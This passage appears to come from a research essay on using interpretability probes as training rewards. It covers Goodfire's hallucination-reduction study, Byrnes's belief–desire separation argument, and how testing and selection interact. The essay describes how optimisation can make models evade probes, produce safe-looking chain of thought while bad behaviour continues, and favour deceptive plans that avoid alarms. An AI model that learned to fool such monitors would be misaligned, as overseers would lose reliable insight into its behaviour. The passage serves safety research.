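The complete system hallucinated 58% less than the original model on held-out prompts, but much of this reduction came from using the probes at run time. The system detected suspect claims, had the trained model write 32 responses to each, used the reward probes to choose one, and inserted it into the answer. The trained model on its own accounted for 10 of the 58 percentage points. The inserted corrections accounted for another 13 directly, and for 35 by making the rest of the answer more accurate. With the same detection and insertion, the untrained model achieved a reduction of roughly 31%, so about half of the full system's reduction needs no training.

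Without insertions, the trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, against 63.6 for the original model, and Gemini preferred its answers in 50.9% of 1,000 comparisons, so it had not simply become evasive. Its scores on ten standard benchmarks stayed within a point of the original's, except on MMLU, where it fell from 69.2 to 67.2.

### Whether the probes survived

In its essay, Goodfire calls it surprising that a probe can still detect hallucinations in the trained model. On that model's hidden states, 85% to 88% of the claims the probe flagged as false were false, and it caught 56% to 61% of all false claims. But this was the detection probe, whose score was never part of the reward, so these results are little evidence of what happens to a probe that training optimises against.

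The reward probes are the better test of whether training altered the relevant representations. Prasad and colleagues used them to choose among 32 responses, applying them either to the trained model's own hidden states or to the frozen copy's. The chosen responses fixed or retracted false claims about equally often either way. This suggests that training had not altered the representations much, although the comparison used only one training run.

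Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, the company's summary of the study, goes further and concludes that changing behaviour is far easier than changing representations. The experiment didn't compare the two. The reward came from a frozen copy of the model, so the trained model could increase its reward only by changing its text, not its own representations.

Some wordings of a false correction might still cause the probes on the frozen copy to classify it as true. The evidence on this point is more encouraging, because the share of false claims that Gemini rated as properly fixed or retracted rose during training. However, Gemini also supplied the labels for the probes, so a false statement that it misclassifies as true could both be rewarded and pass the final evaluation. Prasad and colleagues checked samples by hand to limit this risk, and they acknowledge that further optimisation might eventually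 make the probes unreliable.

The task also suited the method because a model that lacks the relevant knowledge can usually retract its claim. An honest response was therefore nearly always available and well rewarded, so honest behaviour could compete in the sense used in the table above.

### What a frozen copy can and cannot read

When the readout comes from a frozen copy of the model, it depends only on the text, so the same text always gets the same score, whatever internal process produced it. This makes the method close to an ordinary reward model, which also scores text with a trained output layer on top of a language model. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar arrangement, with a linear reward probe on a frozen judge model, and trains the probe on only 450 responses.

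Reading from a frozen copy protects the readout but gives up some of the reason for reading internal states. Nanda hopes that internals could reveal whether a model did something for the right reasons or only because it knew that someone was watching. If a model answers honestly because it expects a check, a frozen copy processing the same words may not form that expectation, so the probe could miss the motive. A frozen copy can be used to judge whether a claim looks false, but it is much less suited to detecting a motive that leaves no trace in the text.

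A frozen probe is a weaker safeguard than a frozen copy of the model. The probe's weights stay fixed, but it reads a network that training keeps changing, so its accuracy can drift even when no gradient passes through it.

### Byrnes's argument about wiring

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, accepts that the straightforward version is almost certainly a very bad idea for language models, but his *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) argues that the danger depends on which parts of a system the reward can change. He uses compassion as an example. People feel bad when they believe a distant friend is suffering, so the brain's reward system must somehow respond to a state inside a learned model of the world.

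In Byrnes's simplified account, the brain stores beliefs and desires separately and updates them in different ways. Beliefs change when predictions fail, and desires change in response to reward. If b is a vector of beliefs, the desire system assigns a plan the value

V = φ·b

Suppose the first entry of b records whether a plan would make a friend suffer, and one plan has b = (1, 0). A negative reward might change φ from (0, 1) to (−2, 1), lowering the plan's value from 0 to −2. The belief stays at (1, 0), because the reward cannot change it and a false belief would produce bad predictions. The readout therefore changes how the system values plans without training it to misrepresent what is being read, which Byrnes describes as a loop that doesn't close.

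There is still a wider feedback loop, as there should be, because new desires lead to new actions, which change the world and then the beliefs. But the reward does not feed back into the accuracy of the readout.

In a correction added on 13 February 2026, Byrnes acknowledged a gap. If a system already has one deceptive plan that triggers an alarm and another that does not, the reward will make the second plan more common once the system happens to try it, and may also reinforce partial steps towards it. Separating beliefs from desires prevents the reward from directly creating such a plan among the beliefs, but it leaves the other cause of evasion, the same selection that let missed cheats take over in the table.

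Byrnes also notes that people sometimes learn to avoid triggering an unpleasant social reaction while still fully understanding the situation. Their beliefs about it stay accurate but no longer influence what they want.

### Whether the separation carries over to language models

Language models trained end to end don't have separate parts for representing facts and choosing the next word. The same weights help with both, so a reward for better replies also changes the layers that a probe reads, even if no gradient passes through the probe.

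*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2026) reports a similar leak in written reasoning. Even when the monitor saw only a model's final output, training could make the reasoning look safe while bad behaviour continued. One cause was that the habit of producing safe-looking output spread to the reasoning. The other was that safe-looking reasoning made safe-looking output more likely, so training reinforced both. Hidden states may not behave the same way, but the result shows that withholding a signal from the monitor doesn't guarantee that training will leave that signal unaffected.

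Goodfire's frozen copy satisfies part of Byrnes's condition, because the reward cannot change the network being read. But in the brain-like design, the system plans with the beliefs being read and keeps updating them as it learns. The trained model doesn't plan with the frozen copy's beliefs, and the reward can still change the beliefs it does plan with. The copy also can't represent what the trained model has learned since the copy was made.

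A reply to Byrnes's post proposes using gradient routing to apply rewards only to the parameters that hold desires, but says nobody knows whether such parameters exist or how to create them without making the model less capable. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* ranks four options from safest to least safe: a true separation, a frozen copy, using a probe on the trained model as a reward, and using a gradient through the probe. The paper also says the separation will probably be hard to achieve in models that companies pretrain and then fine-tune. The ranking is plausible, but no experiment has compared all four options.

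### Keeping some readouts out of training

Developers could retrain the probe as the model changes, which would probably keep the reward accurate for longer. Nanda worries that retraining would also push the model toward representations that probes in general cannot read. A model can evade a fixed probe with a change in only one direction, and a new probe may still work afterward, but that change would not be enough to evade a probe that developers retrain every 100 steps.

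Goodfire proposes keeping an independent check by using some interpretability tools for training and others for testing. Training needs tools that take little compute, while a test before deployment can use slow, thorough ones. As with the second probe discussed earlier, the benefit depends on the tools making different errors, and Goodfire acknowledges that tools built on the same assumptions about how networks represent concepts could fail together. Nanda adds that no one has yet shown that interpretability works as a test, since no existing lie detector seems trustworthy enough.

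Using a readout only as a test does not avoid selection either. A comment on *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* considers a company that discards each model its test catches and trains another until one passes. If c is the chance that a model is misaligned and caught, and u the chance that it is misaligned and missed, the final model is misaligned with probability

u / (1 − c)

With c = 45% and u = 5%, this is about 9%, compared with 50% if the company had deployed its first model untested. In this example, training on the readout would beat that 9% only if it hid fewer than about 1 in 11 of the models that the test would have caught, and made the rest aligned. The formula treats each new model as an independent draw, but models trained on similar data would probably share their faults. A company might therefore discard many models before one passed, and have less reason to trust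 the one that did.
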